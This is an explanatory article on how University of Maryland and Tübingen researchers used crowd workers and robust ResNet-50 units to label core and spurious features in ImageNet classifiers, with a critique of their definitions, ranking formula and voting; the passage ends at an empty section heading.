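# Crowdsourced labeling of core and spurious features in ImageNet classifiers

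## What the audits ask, and the parts of a classifier they examine

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list. It can identify the right category from the object itself or from whatever usually surrounds the object, and its answer doesn't show which it used. For example, photographs of band aids often include fingers, which Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, name as a pattern that tends to accompany a band aid without being part of it. They tested a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, that labels 81 percent of its band aid training pictures correctly. Paid annotators had judged that two visual features tied to this class were not part of the band aid. For each feature, Singla and Feizi took the 65 band aid pictures that show it most strongly and added mild noise to the regions where it appears. Accuracy dropped by 41.5 percentage points for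 one feature and 43.1 for the other. The regions have soft edges, so some of the noise may have fallen on the band aid, but a network that relied only on the band aid should have lost far less accuracy.

Between 2021 and 2023, a group centered at the University of Maryland and another at the University of Tübingen searched systematically for such cases in networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs. In their audits, both groups took a single unit near the end of a network (or, in Tübingen, a weighted combination of units) and found the images that activated it most strongly. They then showed those images to people, who judged whether the unit or combination responds to the object or to the context.

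### ImageNet

ImageNet dates from 2009, when commonly used image datasets held only tens of thousands of pictures (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024). The audits use ImageNet-1k, the subset that the organizers of an annual competition settled on in 2012. It has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, or about 1,300 for most classes, plus 50 validation photographs per class (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

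To build ImageNet, the organizers searched Flickr and other image search engines for each class name. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each picture showed the object. A later check of 1,500 test pictures found five wrong labels. The labels are accurate, but they record only that the object is somewhere in the picture. In the average class, a single instance of the object covers about 36 percent of the image, which leaves room for other things. Ordinary classifiers train on the labels alone, but in 2011 the organizers added a task in which a program also had to draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned the object's appearance or its surroundings.

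### From image to class score

A network such as ResNet-50 works in two stages. A long stack of layers first reduces the pixels to a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in this case. That list is the *penultimate layer*, and each number is the activation of one unit, or *neural feature*. The last layer then multiplies every activation by a weight specific to the class and adds up the results. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the score of class *k* for an image *x* as

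$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj}\,\phi(x)_j + b_k$$

where $\phi(x)_j$ is the activation of unit *j*, $w_{kj}$ is the weight that connects this unit to the class, $b_k$ is a constant and *D* is the number of units. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

The audits examine this layer because everything the network has extracted from the picture passes through it, and the arithmetic after it is simple. A unit that is active on band aid pictures and has a large positive weight for "band aid" adds a lot to the score for that class, whatever the unit responds to. Finding out what it responds to is the hard part, because the units are not labeled.

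Annotators label *class-feature pairs*, each consisting of one neural feature and one class. The class is needed because the same feature can be part of the object in one class and background in another. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) shows a unit that seems to respond to mountains. It matters for alpine ibex, ski and marmot, where the mountain is scenery, and also for mountain, valley and volcano, where the label names the mountain. A feature is *core* for a class when its visual pattern is part of the object that the class names, and *spurious* when the pattern often appears with the object but is not part of it. Singla and Feizi needed more than one attempt to put this distinction to annotators.

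A "spurious" feature in this sense can still be useful. A flame is not part of a matchstick, but it is decent evidence that a matchstick is present, especially when the glare hides the stick. People use context too. Relying on such a cue becomes a problem when the context changes or the cue appears without the object.

### Why training for accuracy does not favor the object

Standard training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss as small as possible, where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label *y*:

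$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

This expression does not include the location of the evidence in the picture. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) uses otters as an example. If many otter photographs contain water, a unit that responds to water helps lower the loss on them, so training strengthens its weight as it would for a unit that responds to fur. The classifier may then do worse on otters on land.

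Testing on ImageNet's validation pictures will mostly fail to reveal this, because they came from the same kind of search as the training pictures and carry the same associations. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call decision rules shortcuts if they do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that generalized badly from one hospital to another because it had learned to identify the hospital the training data came from.

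### Adversarial training and readable units

Reading a unit by looking at images works poorly in an ordinary network. Someone can change a picture so slightly that no person notices and still push the prediction, or a unit's activation, almost anywhere. A high activation therefore need not correspond to anything visible. *Adversarial training* works against this. At each step the procedure searches for the small change $\delta$ to the training image that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the network to do well on the changed image:

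$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits the overall size of the change. A network trained with such a limit is called a *robust model*, and the Maryland audits use one trained with $\varepsilon = 3$.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, argue that this training pushes a network toward features that people also use, because it forces the network to ignore changes that people ignore. Two of their experiments support this. In the first, they altered one picture until its penultimate activations nearly matched those of an unrelated picture. With a standard network the altered picture still looked much like the original, while with a robust one it came to resemble the other picture. In the second, they altered an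 image to make a single unit as active as possible. This produced patterns that meant nothing to a viewer in standard networks, but recognizable things such as stripes or red limbs in robust ones. For a given unit in a robust network, the same pattern emerged from different starting images and also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

Making the model robust lowers its accuracy. On ImageNet, their standard ResNet-50 scored 76.1 percent and the robust one 57.9 percent. Few people would deploy the robust model, so the audits use it mainly to find visual patterns, and then test whether other classifiers rely on them.

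### Searching for suspected cues

Before these audits, researchers who wanted to know whether a classifier relied on context usually started by listing the cues they suspected it used. They then paid people to label each image for those cues, which becomes expensive with a thousand classes and over a million images. In some cases they also needed new pictures without the usual association, such as cows on a beach instead of on grass.

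*Noise or Signal* (2020) is an example of the second approach. It tests classifiers on edited ImageNet pictures, some with the object removed and others with the object on a new background. Classifiers could often identify the class from the background alone. The gap in accuracy between pictures with a background from the object's own class and pictures with a random background measures how much classifiers rely on backgrounds in general, but it does not identify the particular cue behind each class. A test built around backgrounds would not lead anyone to suspect that a classifier uses fingers to recognize band aids, and nobody can look through a million photographs to list every possible cue by hand.

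### Barlow

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, replaced the list of candidates with the units of a robust model. Their method, Barlow, explains the errors of any classifier network. A separate robust ResNet-50 computes 2,048 activations for each image, which roughly describe its content. The analyst picks a group of images, either all those labeled "purse" or all those the classifier predicts to be "purse". Barlow keeps the 20 units whose activations carry the most information about whether the classifier got an image wrong. It then fits a decision tree, at most three levels deep, that splits the group by thresholds on those units. When a branch contains many errors and has a high error rate, a person inspects the unit used for the split and works out what was missing from the images.

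A standard ResNet-50, for instance, misclassifies 30.9 percent of purse images. The rate rises to 41.8 percent when a unit that seems to respond to buckles is weakly active, and those images account for 64 percent of all purse errors. A buckle is part of the purse, so the network relies too heavily on a legitimate feature. Dog collars, by contrast, are context. The network's "Rhodesian ridgeback" predictions are wrong 20.9 percent of the time overall, but 31.8 percent of the time when the collar unit is weakly active.

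All of this depends on people being able to interpret the units. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) had cautioned that claims about robust models and human perception rested mostly on visualizations, not an in-depth study. Singla and colleagues supplied part of such a study. Mechanical Turk workers gave 5,971 answers about 1,200 visualizations, and their average ratings for both ease and confidence were above 3 for more than 800 features. In a separate study, all 14 machine learning practitioners could describe the features for at least one of two groups of images, and ten could do so for both. One remarked that a unit looked like a hair detector and should have nothing to do with seat belts. The crowd study included no standard units for comparison, so it shows that many robust units are interpretable but not how much more interpretable they are than standard ones.

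Later human tests of other networks suggest that better models do not necessarily have more readable features. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), 377 participants judged features from six vision transformers, a newer type of network. The features of large general-purpose models were harder to read than those of supervised models of the same size, and readability was unrelated to performance on other tasks.

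Singla and Feizi's objection to Barlow is that it begins with errors. Suppose a network classifies every otter correctly because of the water. There are then no mistakes for the decision tree to explain, and Barlow reports nothing, although this is the case an auditor would most like to catch. (Singla led both projects, so the criticism is partly of earlier work by the same author.)

### A final layer small enough to inspect

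Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, simplified the last layer instead of examining errors. They kept the penultimate layer unchanged and refitted the final weights with a penalty that drives most of them to zero. An ImageNet class can then depend on about 20 features instead of 2,048, with little loss of accuracy. In their main comparison, a standard network's accuracy fell from 74.0 to 72.2 percent.

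They also tested whether the sparse layer helps people understand the network. Workers saw five features and their weights for an unnamed class, then picked which of three images they thought the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63 percent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 percent with the original one, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

For spurious patterns, Wong and colleagues showed workers three images from each of two classes, all of which strongly activate the same feature. Workers said whether the images shared a pattern, described it, and judged for each class whether the pattern was part of the object or of its surroundings. The researchers included a second class because images of a single class have many things in common, most of them unrelated to the feature. They also edited images by hand, and the results supported some of the workers'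 answers. Adding a chain-link fence could change the sparse network's prediction to "ballplayer", and adding water could change it to "snorkel".

Singla and Feizi write that Wong and colleagues' method cannot analyze standard models, which are more accurate and more common in practice. That seems too strong, since Wong and colleagues report sparse layers and worker judgments for standard ImageNet classifiers. But they relied on robust models for the synthetic feature images in their main text, because those of standard models are hard to parse, and the network they inspect has a new final layer, so it is not quite the one people use. Singla and Feizi's second complaint is stronger. Workers saw whole photographs without the region that activates the feature marked, and photographs from two different classes can still share several patterns.

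*Salient ImageNet* combines the two approaches by using robust units as pattern detectors, as Barlow does, and asking people whether each pattern belongs to the object, as Wong and colleagues do. It adds highlighted regions, and it picks features by how much they contribute to a class score, so it can be used on a network that makes no errors. As the Barlow paper cautions, when the classifier under study is a different network, the robust units describe the images and need not be part of that classifier's own representation. A "spurious" label therefore identifies a cue that one robust network uses and that others could use, but a separate test is needed to determine whether they do.

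### Chronology

Singla and Feizi posted the first audit, which covers 232 classes, in October 2021 and presented it the following year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. In March 2022, Singla and colleagues extended it to all 1,000 classes in *Core Risk Minimization*. In December 2022, Wang and colleagues used the crowd's labels to rank the images in each class by how much spurious context they contain. That same month, Neuhaus and colleagues published the Tübingen audit, in which a machine learning researcher labeled the features and a second person checked every feature marked as spurious. The audit appeared at the vision conference ICCV in 2023.

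## Choosing the features and making them visible

The robust ResNet-50 in the Maryland audits has 2,048 neural features, which makes about two million class-feature pairs for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Singla and Feizi paid ten cents per answer and collected five answers per pair, so labeling every pair would cost about a million dollars. Much of that would be spent on features that hardly matter, since Wong and colleagues had found that about 20 features are enough for a class. Singla and Feizi therefore needed a rule for picking a few features per class. They also needed a way to show annotators what each feature responds to.

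### Ranking features by importance

For each class *i*, Singla and Feizi take all the training images that the robust model assigns to that class, whether or not the label agrees. They average the activation of each unit *j* over these images and multiply the average by the weight that connects the unit to the class:

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}^{(i)}_j \, w_{ij}$$

Here $\bar{r}^{(i)}_j$ is the average activation and $w_{ij}$ is the weight. Their product is the *feature importance* of unit *j* for class *i*, and the feature with the *k*-th highest importance has rank *k*. A class score is the sum of all 2,048 activations times their weights, plus the constant $b_i$, so a feature's importance is the amount it contributes to the average score of class *i* on these images.

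The following example has three features and invented numbers.

| Feature | Mean activation | Weight | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

Feature A ranks first because its weight and average activation are both fairly high. B has the largest weight but a low average activation. C has the highest average activation, but its weight is so small that this adds little to its importance. In the real audit, annotators review the five most important features for each class.

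Averaging can hide a feature that strongly affects a few images. Suppose B is inactive on nine images out of ten and has an activation of 1.0 on the tenth. It then adds 2.0 to that image's score, five times what A adds on average, but still ranks below A. The formula also leaves out other classes. If a mountain unit adds the same amount to the scores of alpine ibex and marmot, it doesn't affect which of the two scores higher, but the formula still counts its full contribution to both.

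### Why the ranking does not use errors

Barlow ranked units by the mutual information between a unit's activation *F* and *E*, a variable that is 1 when the classifier gets an image wrong and 0 when it gets it right:

$$I(F;E) = H(E) - H(E \mid F)$$

$H(E)$ is the uncertainty about whether the classifier errs on a randomly chosen image, and $H(E \mid F)$ is the uncertainty that remains after observing a unit's activation. The unit's score is the difference between the two, so it cannot exceed $H(E)$. If a network classifies every otter image correctly by relying on the water, $H(E)$ is zero and so is every unit's score.

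Classes with very few errors come close to this case. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classifies 99.4 percent of the training pictures of sorrels (reddish-brown horses), or all but about eight of 1,300. $H(E)$ is then about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.89 bits for purses, which the same network gets wrong 31 percent of the time. A search that starts from the sorrel errors would have only those eight or so pictures to work with. Yet workers judged one of the five top features for sorrel to be background, and mild noise in the regions where it appears lowered accuracy by 12.3 points.

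Importance also depends only on the robust model, so the same list of features can be used to test any number of classifiers, provided that the robust model is representative of the others.

### Where to stop

Singla and Feizi chose to examine five features per class. That number doesn't follow from the formula. They describe it as adjustable, and their own results suggest that it is low. At each of the five ranks, workers found spurious features in at least 19 of the 232 audited classes, and ranks 4 and 5 had more than ranks 1 to 3. They conclude that a more thorough audit may need to go past five. Their counts therefore leave out any spurious features ranked lower, and the trend suggests that there are quite a few. At their rates, answers on 20 features for each of the 1,000 classes would cost about $10,000, compared with $2,500 for five.

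Some of the highest-ranked features are spurious. Unit 925 ranks first for both hippopotamus and red-breasted merganser (a diving duck) and second for American coot, and workers labeled it spurious for all three. These animals have little in common except that they live in and around water.

A feature with a low rank can still have a large effect on other networks. When Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions of the spurious feature at rank 1 for bullet train, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell by only 1.5 points. For the one at rank 5 for sandbar, it fell by 60 points, more than in any example they show from ranks 1 to 4. The comparison is rough because the marked regions differ in size, and so does the total noise. But rank is a property of the robust model, and a feature that contributes modestly to that model may matter much more in another classifier.

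### Top images, heatmap and feature attack

Annotators see each feature in three forms, all based on the same five photographs. Of the images that the robust model assigns to the class, these are the five that activate the unit most. Because the photographs are chosen separately for each class, the same unit can come with very different pictures. Unit 595, for example, responds to flowers. Wang and colleagues, who use the same three views, show it for the class daisy, where the flower is the object, and for monarch butterfly, where it is not.

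The photographs alone often don't show what a feature responds to. Most of them contain the object, since the model predicted its class, and the object tends to appear with its usual surroundings. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top images would probably show birds, and a viewer could just as well conclude that it responds to beaks, claws, greenery or blue sky.

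**The heatmap** narrows this down by marking a region. A ResNet-50 computes a unit's activation in two steps. It first produces a *feature map*, a coarse grid of values for different parts of the image (7 by 7 values for a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels), and then averages the grid into one number. Singla and Feizi go back to the grid as it was before averaging. They scale its values to lie between 0 and 1 and enlarge it to the size of the photograph. The result is the *neural activation map*. If $A_j(x)$ is the feature map of unit *j* for image *x*, it is

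$$M_j(x) = \mathrm{resize}\!\left(\frac{A_j(x)-\min A_j(x)}{\max A_j(x)-\min A_j(x)}\right)$$

For the heatmap, they convert these values to colors, with red for the highest, and lay them over the photograph.

Singla and colleagues had introduced this view in the Barlow paper, using one unit as an example. Its top images don't make clear whether it responds to sky, water or ground, but in the heatmaps the red area is on the ground.

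Each value in the heatmap's grid stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so the red area cannot follow the outline of something thin and usually spills onto whatever is next to it. Each image is also scaled separately, so its highest value becomes 1 even if the unit is barely active. The colors therefore show where in an image the unit is most active, but not how active it is. This matters little for the top five images, where activation is high anyway.

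**The feature attack** is for cases in which the red area covers several things. Starting from one of the five photographs, it changes the pixels so as to make the unit as active as possible:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \phi(x+\delta)_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \rho$$

The method is gradient ascent, in which each step moves the pixels in the direction that raises the activation fastest. Singla and Feizi take 25 steps of size 40 and set the limit on the total change, $\rho$, to 500. Barlow had used the same limit with 500 steps of size 1. Two images of this size can be at most 388 apart in ordinary Euclidean distance on pixel values from 0 to 1. If $\rho$ is measured this way, the limit hardly restricts the changes, which are meant to be obvious.

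Singla and Feizi illustrate the attack with pictures of a cougar behind wires. The heatmap covers both the animal and the wires, but the attack strengthens the wires, so the unit responds to the wires and is context for the class cougar. A monkey example in the Barlow paper is less clear. The heatmaps fall on the body in one picture, the tail in another and the face in a third, while the attack brings out limbs and a tail. Singla and colleagues treat this as conclusive, but the limbs and tail appear on a green background, so the unit may not respond to the animal alone.

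Workers rely on the heatmap much more than on the feature attack. In Barlow's crowd study, workers named the heatmap as the most useful view in 43 percent of answers, the attack in 18 percent, both in 32 percent and neither in 7 percent. Singla and Feizi asked workers to explain their labels and counted how often the explanations used the words printed above the two views. Workers used "highlighted", the word for the heatmap, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", the word for the attack, 29 times. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, which told workers that they could ignore the attack unless the red area overlapped several objects, but the labels still depend mostly on where the red area falls.

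### Cues without a location

That dependence is a problem for cues that don't occupy their own region of the image. Singla and Feizi warn that their approach might not find signals such as gender or race. If a unit responds to faces of a particular gender, the heatmap will mark the face, just as it would for a unit that responds to any face. Heatmaps also can't isolate properties of a whole photograph. One practitioner in the Barlow study suspected that the network did well on water jugs only in professional photographs or on a clean background. A heatmap can mark the background, but not the professional quality of the photograph.

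Wang and colleagues partly solved this problem by showing the images that activate a unit *least* next to those that activate it most. They tried this on Celeb-A, a dataset of celebrity portraits, with a classifier that distinguishes blond from brown hair. They kept the robust ImageNet features and fitted only a new last layer. For some of the important units, the heatmaps highlighted faces instead of hair, which was suspicious but did not identify the cue. Comparing the photographs did, because the people in the top images appeared to be of one race and those in the bottom images of another. A classifier might therefore associate brown skin with brown hair and fail on blond people with brown skin. The comparison worked because people notice this cue at a glance. It would help less with a subtle difference in lighting or image processing.

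### How well people read single units

The audits assume that a person can look at a few images and work out what a unit responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on 767 units from nine networks, including a robust ResNet-50, with more than 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers. In each trial, a worker saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine at the opposite extreme. The worker then picked which of two new photographs activates the unit more, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

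With real photographs as examples, workers were right about 80 percent of the time, and the nine networks differed little. The robust ResNet-50 had no practically relevant advantage. When the examples were synthetic images generated to maximize the unit's activation, workers did substantially better with the robust ResNet-50 than with the standard one, though still far worse than with photographs. *Adversarial training* therefore seems to help most with synthetic images. The closest thing to these in the audits is the feature attack, which workers seldom mention. The comparison is imperfect because Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from many layers and showed no heatmaps, and their synthetic images started from random noise, whereas a feature attack starts from a real photograph.

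Synthetic images may also mislead because of how a network processes them. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) finds that in most of Inception-V1, an older network, synthetic images made for the last layer are processed along very different paths from natural ones. An image can therefore activate a unit strongly without resembling what activates it in practice. The paper suggests that this may explain why people in two earlier experiments learned more from photographs.

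The 80 percent also comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were at the extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two non-robust networks with less extreme photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of activation, and with synthetic examples workers did little better than chance. People who understand a unit's strongest responses may therefore understand little about its ordinary ones. This matters for the audits because they apply a label based on five top images to many more.

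According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, even the easy score is too high. The paper repeats the task but replaces the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have had to guess, but they were right 60.0 percent of the time for a standard ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer. A participant can often find the answer by elimination, from an idea of what the unit does *not* respond to. Subtracting these baselines reverses the ranking of the two networks. The ResNet scored 83 percent in the original study, 23 points above its baseline, while the transformer scored 80 percent, 27 points above its baseline.

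Averages also hide large differences between units of the same network. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with an automatic measure of image similarity. Its scores for individual units correlated with the human results at 0.80, about as high as the noise in those results allows. They then used the measure to find the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units to interpret in each of two networks. The predicted scores averaged 0.99 for the easy units and about 0.6 for the hard ones, and new participants' scores were close to both averages. Across 835 networks, more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units.

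Some units are hard to interpret because they respond to more than one thing. In the Barlow study, four practitioners could describe only one of their two groups, partly because some features combined two or more concepts, such as sky and wires. In other cases, they could not tell how a picture's appearance related to the activation, and they wanted more than five examples. Another participant noted that the network seemed to use the same features for zebra patterns and spatulas. If a unit responds to both the object and its context, neither "core" nor "spurious" describes it well. One way around this problem is to use combinations of units, as the Tübingen audit does.

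*Capability ≠ Interpretability* also uses combinations, which it finds with sparse autoencoders, a method that breaks a network's activations down into thousands of directions, each meant to capture one concept. It replaces the choice between two photographs with tasks that cannot be solved by elimination. Participants see nine top images with heatmaps and a synthetic image, much like the display in the Maryland audits. Some then click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph. Scores for the six networks ranged from 71 to 86, on a scale where 50 is chance. None was a robust ResNet, so the numbers do not carry over directly, but they suggest that people can learn from such a display where a feature will appear.

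Across six networks, those whose features are active in small, confined regions did better on this test, with a correlation of 0.91. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship of this kind among single units, so the correlation doesn't show that water, sky and other broad backgrounds are harder to interpret than parts of objects. If they were, the crowd's labels would be least reliable for the features that the audits are mainly meant to find.

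Other participants described the feature in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained without labels, although it came last on both the clicking task and how well people's descriptions agreed. Similarly, workers in the Barlow study found one unit for the class scuba diver easy to describe, but their short descriptions were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face".

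Annotators in the audits have an easier task because they don't have to name the pattern. Five people who disagree about what a unit responds to can still agree on whether the red area is on the diver or the water.

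## The question put to crowd workers

In *Causal ImageNet*, the first version of their paper, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked workers the same multiple-choice question about every class-feature pair, which was whether the pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. They chose this wording after a more obvious definition of "spurious" led workers to label parts of a dog as context.

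### The form

The form has two panels side by side. The left panel shows the neural feature in the three views that the audits use. The right panel describes the class with its name and definition from WordNet (the database of English words from which ImageNet takes its classes), a broader category, links to Wikipedia and three photographs from the validation set.

Workers need the right panel because many ImageNet classes are obscure. Few people know offhand that a jacamar is a bird and a titi is a monkey. The definition also clarifies what the photographs leave ambiguous. For example, three pictures of a potter's wheel may all include a pot and a pair of hands, and someone who has never seen such a wheel could take the pot for part of it.

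After choosing one of the three answers, workers rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and give a reason. "Main object" counts as a vote for core, and either of the other answers counts as a vote for spurious. Combining those two makes sense because neither the flower under a butterfly nor the sky behind it is part of the butterfly. It also means workers don't have to agree on whether a mountain is an object or part of the background.

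There is no answer for workers who can't tell what the unit responds to, or who think it responds to the object and its surroundings together. They have to pick one anyway. They can signal doubt through the confidence rating, but the rating has no effect on the label. (Singla and Feizi did offer "unclear" as an answer in their second crowd study, on heatmaps.)

Two of the three answers count as spurious, so a worker who clicks at random votes for spurious two times out of three. Five such workers would label 79 percent of features spurious. The actual share across the 1,000 classes was about one in eight, so random clicking can't have been common. A few careless workers could still have tipped close votes toward spurious.

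### Workers, pay and time

A majority of the five votes on each pair decided its label. Workers needed at least 1,000 completed tasks on Mechanical Turk and an approval rate of at least 95 percent. Singla and Feizi also rejected short, generic reasons such as "good" or "nice". They describe no test questions with known answers, so the written reasons were their main check on whether a worker had looked at the images.

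Workers reportedly earned an average of $8 an hour. At ten cents per task, that works out to 80 tasks an hour, or 45 seconds each. In that time a worker had to look at 15 images of the feature and three of the class, read the definition, choose an answer and write a reason. That is plenty of time to recognize water behind a duck, but it leaves little time to follow a Wikipedia link about an unfamiliar bird.

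The reported number of tasks per worker doesn't fit the study's design. Singla and Feizi report that 205 workers completed an average of 5.66 tasks each, or about 1,160 in total. The first audit had 1,160 class-feature pairs, and five answers per pair would require 5,800 tasks. They probably divided the number of pairs, instead of the number of answers, by the number of workers. If so, the true average is about 28 tasks per worker.

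The numbers for the other 768 classes do add up. Singla and colleagues report 137 workers who completed an average of 140.15 tasks each, or 19,200 in total, which is exactly five answers for each of 3,840 pairs. More than three quarters of the labels therefore come from a smaller group of workers who each did far more tasks. If the pace was the same, the average worker spent nearly two hours. Neither paper reports how many tasks the busiest workers did. One person who misread the question could have voted on hundreds of pairs, although changing the result for any pair would have taken two more wrong votes.

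### Defining "spurious"

An obvious definition of a spurious feature, something that could disappear from the picture without changing the correct label, is too broad. It covers the water around an otter, but also almost any single part of an object, since people can usually recognize the object from the other parts. When Singla and Feizi used a definition of this kind, workers called a dog's limbs spurious. Their answer was reasonable, because a dog whose legs are hidden behind a sofa is still a dog.

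Singla and Feizi replaced this with the definition based on belonging, under which core features are always part of the object. A dog's leg is therefore a core feature, even if people can recognize the dog without seeing it.

The word "always" makes the definition stricter than the question on the form. Barlow found that buckles matter for purses, but only some purses have them, so a buckle is neither core nor spurious if the definition is read literally. A worker who sees a buckle on a purse will presumably answer "main object", so the labels follow a looser reading.

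There is also a formal version. Let *Y* be the label, *C* the core cue and *S* the spurious cue. Then *S* is spurious if the label is independent of it once *C* is known:

$$Y \perp S \mid C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad P(Y \mid C, S) = P(Y \mid C)$$

In words, someone who already knows the core cue learns nothing more about the label from the spurious one. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that this is incomplete, and it can misclassify cues. Suppose *C* is brown fur, which otters share with weasels. Among pictures with brown fur, water makes "otter" more likely, so the equation fails and water doesn't count as spurious. Now suppose *C* is a clear view of the head, which is enough to settle the label. Then water adds nothing, as intended, but neither do the paws and tail, so they also count as spurious, as the dog's limbs did. To avoid this, *C* has to include every part of the object.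 Someone must therefore decide what the parts are before applying the formula, which is what the workers are there to do.

In later work, Wang and colleagues partly return to the rejected definition. They describe a spurious cue as one that an image can lack and still belong to the class, and that can also appear in images of other classes. A dog's limbs meet both conditions, since a picture of a dog doesn't have to show them and cats have limbs too. The definition doesn't affect the labels, because the workers answered the same question as in the first audit. That question is therefore a better guide to what the labels mean than the definitions in the papers.

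### Hard cases

Workers labeled all five top features for space bar as spurious. Where those features respond to other keys, the label is correct, because those keys are part of the keyboard and not the space bar. ImageNet also has a class for computer keyboards, for which the same keys would be core. But almost every photograph of a space bar includes other keys, and without them the blank strip of plastic would be hard to recognize, so it is unclear what a network should have learned instead.

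The flame of a match, which workers labeled spurious, poses a different problem from the water near an otter, because the match produces the flame. In *Causal ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi also described spurious features as "causally unrelated to the true label", which is plainly untrue of a flame. Singla and colleagues show a picture in which most of the matchstick lies outside the frame. Its core features are much less active than usual, and the robust model identifies the class from the flame. The formal definition doesn't cover this case either, because the flame is informative when the core cue is missing.

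Singla and colleagues also checked how often spurious features help in this way. For each of 324 classes with at least one core and one spurious feature, they took the images that the robust model assigned to the class and compared the wrong assignments with the correct ones. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had higher spurious activations and lower core activations than the correct ones, which suggests that context caused the errors. For example, the model classified a fireboat as an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes, the wrongly assigned images had higher core activations and lower spurious activations, so the spurious features helped the model exclude images that resembled the object but lacked its usual context. In the remaining classes, the wrongly assigned images did not have higher activations of one kind and lower activations of the other.

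Neuhaus and colleagues use a stricter test, counting a feature as harmful only if it is enough on its own to make the classifier predict the class.

An object's contents are also hard to classify. Books could count as spurious for a bookcase, since an empty bookcase is still a bookcase. But a bookcase is for storing books, and any definition on the form would probably mention them, so a worker could reasonably answer "main object". Workers faced a similar case with plates. They labeled unit 2025, which Singla and Feizi identify as food, as spurious for that class. The form has no rule for contents, so five other workers might have voted differently.

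The question works least well for places. In ImageNet classes such as lakeside, sandbar and promontory, the scene is the object, so it makes little sense to ask whether a stretch of water is the main object or the background of a lakeside. Wang and colleagues write that water is not spurious for lakeshore, which is the same ImageNet class as lakeside. Workers nevertheless labeled at least one of the top five features as spurious for each of these three classes. They may have been right, for instance if the unit responds to the sky, but the form does little to help them decide where a promontory ends and its background begins.

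### One feature, several labels

The answer also depends on which class is in the right panel, as with the mountain and flower units described earlier. Workers labeled the flower unit as spurious for bee and sulphur butterfly as well as monarch butterfly. A unit therefore has to be labeled separately for each class that uses it. Labeling each unit only once would have reduced the work from 5,000 judgments to at most 2,048. Singla and colleagues see the mountain unit as a sign that networks in general are very good at recognizing patterns but can be poor at distinguishing which patterns are essential to which class.

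Because classes share units, their labels can show whether workers treated the same pattern consistently. Workers labeled unit 925, which seems to respond to water, "spurious" for black swan, drake, hippopotamus, merganser and coot. This is mildly reassuring, but Singla and Feizi present most of these cases as examples of spurious features. If workers had labeled water "core" for some other duck, that duck wouldn't be among the examples. A proper check would take all the classes for which a unit was in the top five and look for similar classes with opposite labels.

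### The vote on the Alpine ibex

The data for such a check are public on the Maryland group's website, which has a page for each class-feature pair showing the images workers saw and all five responses. Salient ImageNet's page *feature 1256*, for example, covers the most important feature for the class pier, which workers labeled core. Wang and colleagues reproduce the page for unit 389, the third most important feature for the class Alpine ibex, a wild mountain goat. The vote on that feature was close.

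| Answer | Confidence | Reason (paraphrased) |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | 4 | The focus is on the animal's leg and head |
| Background | 3 | The ibex is the main object, but the focus is on the background |
| Background | 5 | The focus is on the mountain behind the ibex |
| Main object | 3 | The red area is on the ibex |
| Separate object | 5 | The focus is on the mountain, which is not part of the ibex |

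The workers voted three to two for spurious. That majority depended on combining the two kinds of context, because "main object" and "background" had two votes each. The confidence ratings support the outcome, since two of the three workers who voted for spurious gave a 5, while the two who voted for core gave a 4 and a 3.

The workers disagreed about where the red area was, not about whether a mountain is part of an ibex. The heatmap is coarse and an ibex usually stands on rock, so the red can cover some of both. A sharper heatmap might have helped, but a clearer definition of "spurious" wouldn't have. With the dog's limbs, workers could see the pattern well enough but had a bad rule for classifying it. The final label doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement, but the written reasons often do.

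The dataset does not distinguish a label decided by three votes to two from a unanimous one. The appendix to *Core Risk Minimization* describes a threshold of four votes out of five for the second crowd study, on heatmaps. With that threshold, the ibex feature would have had no label.

### How often workers agreed

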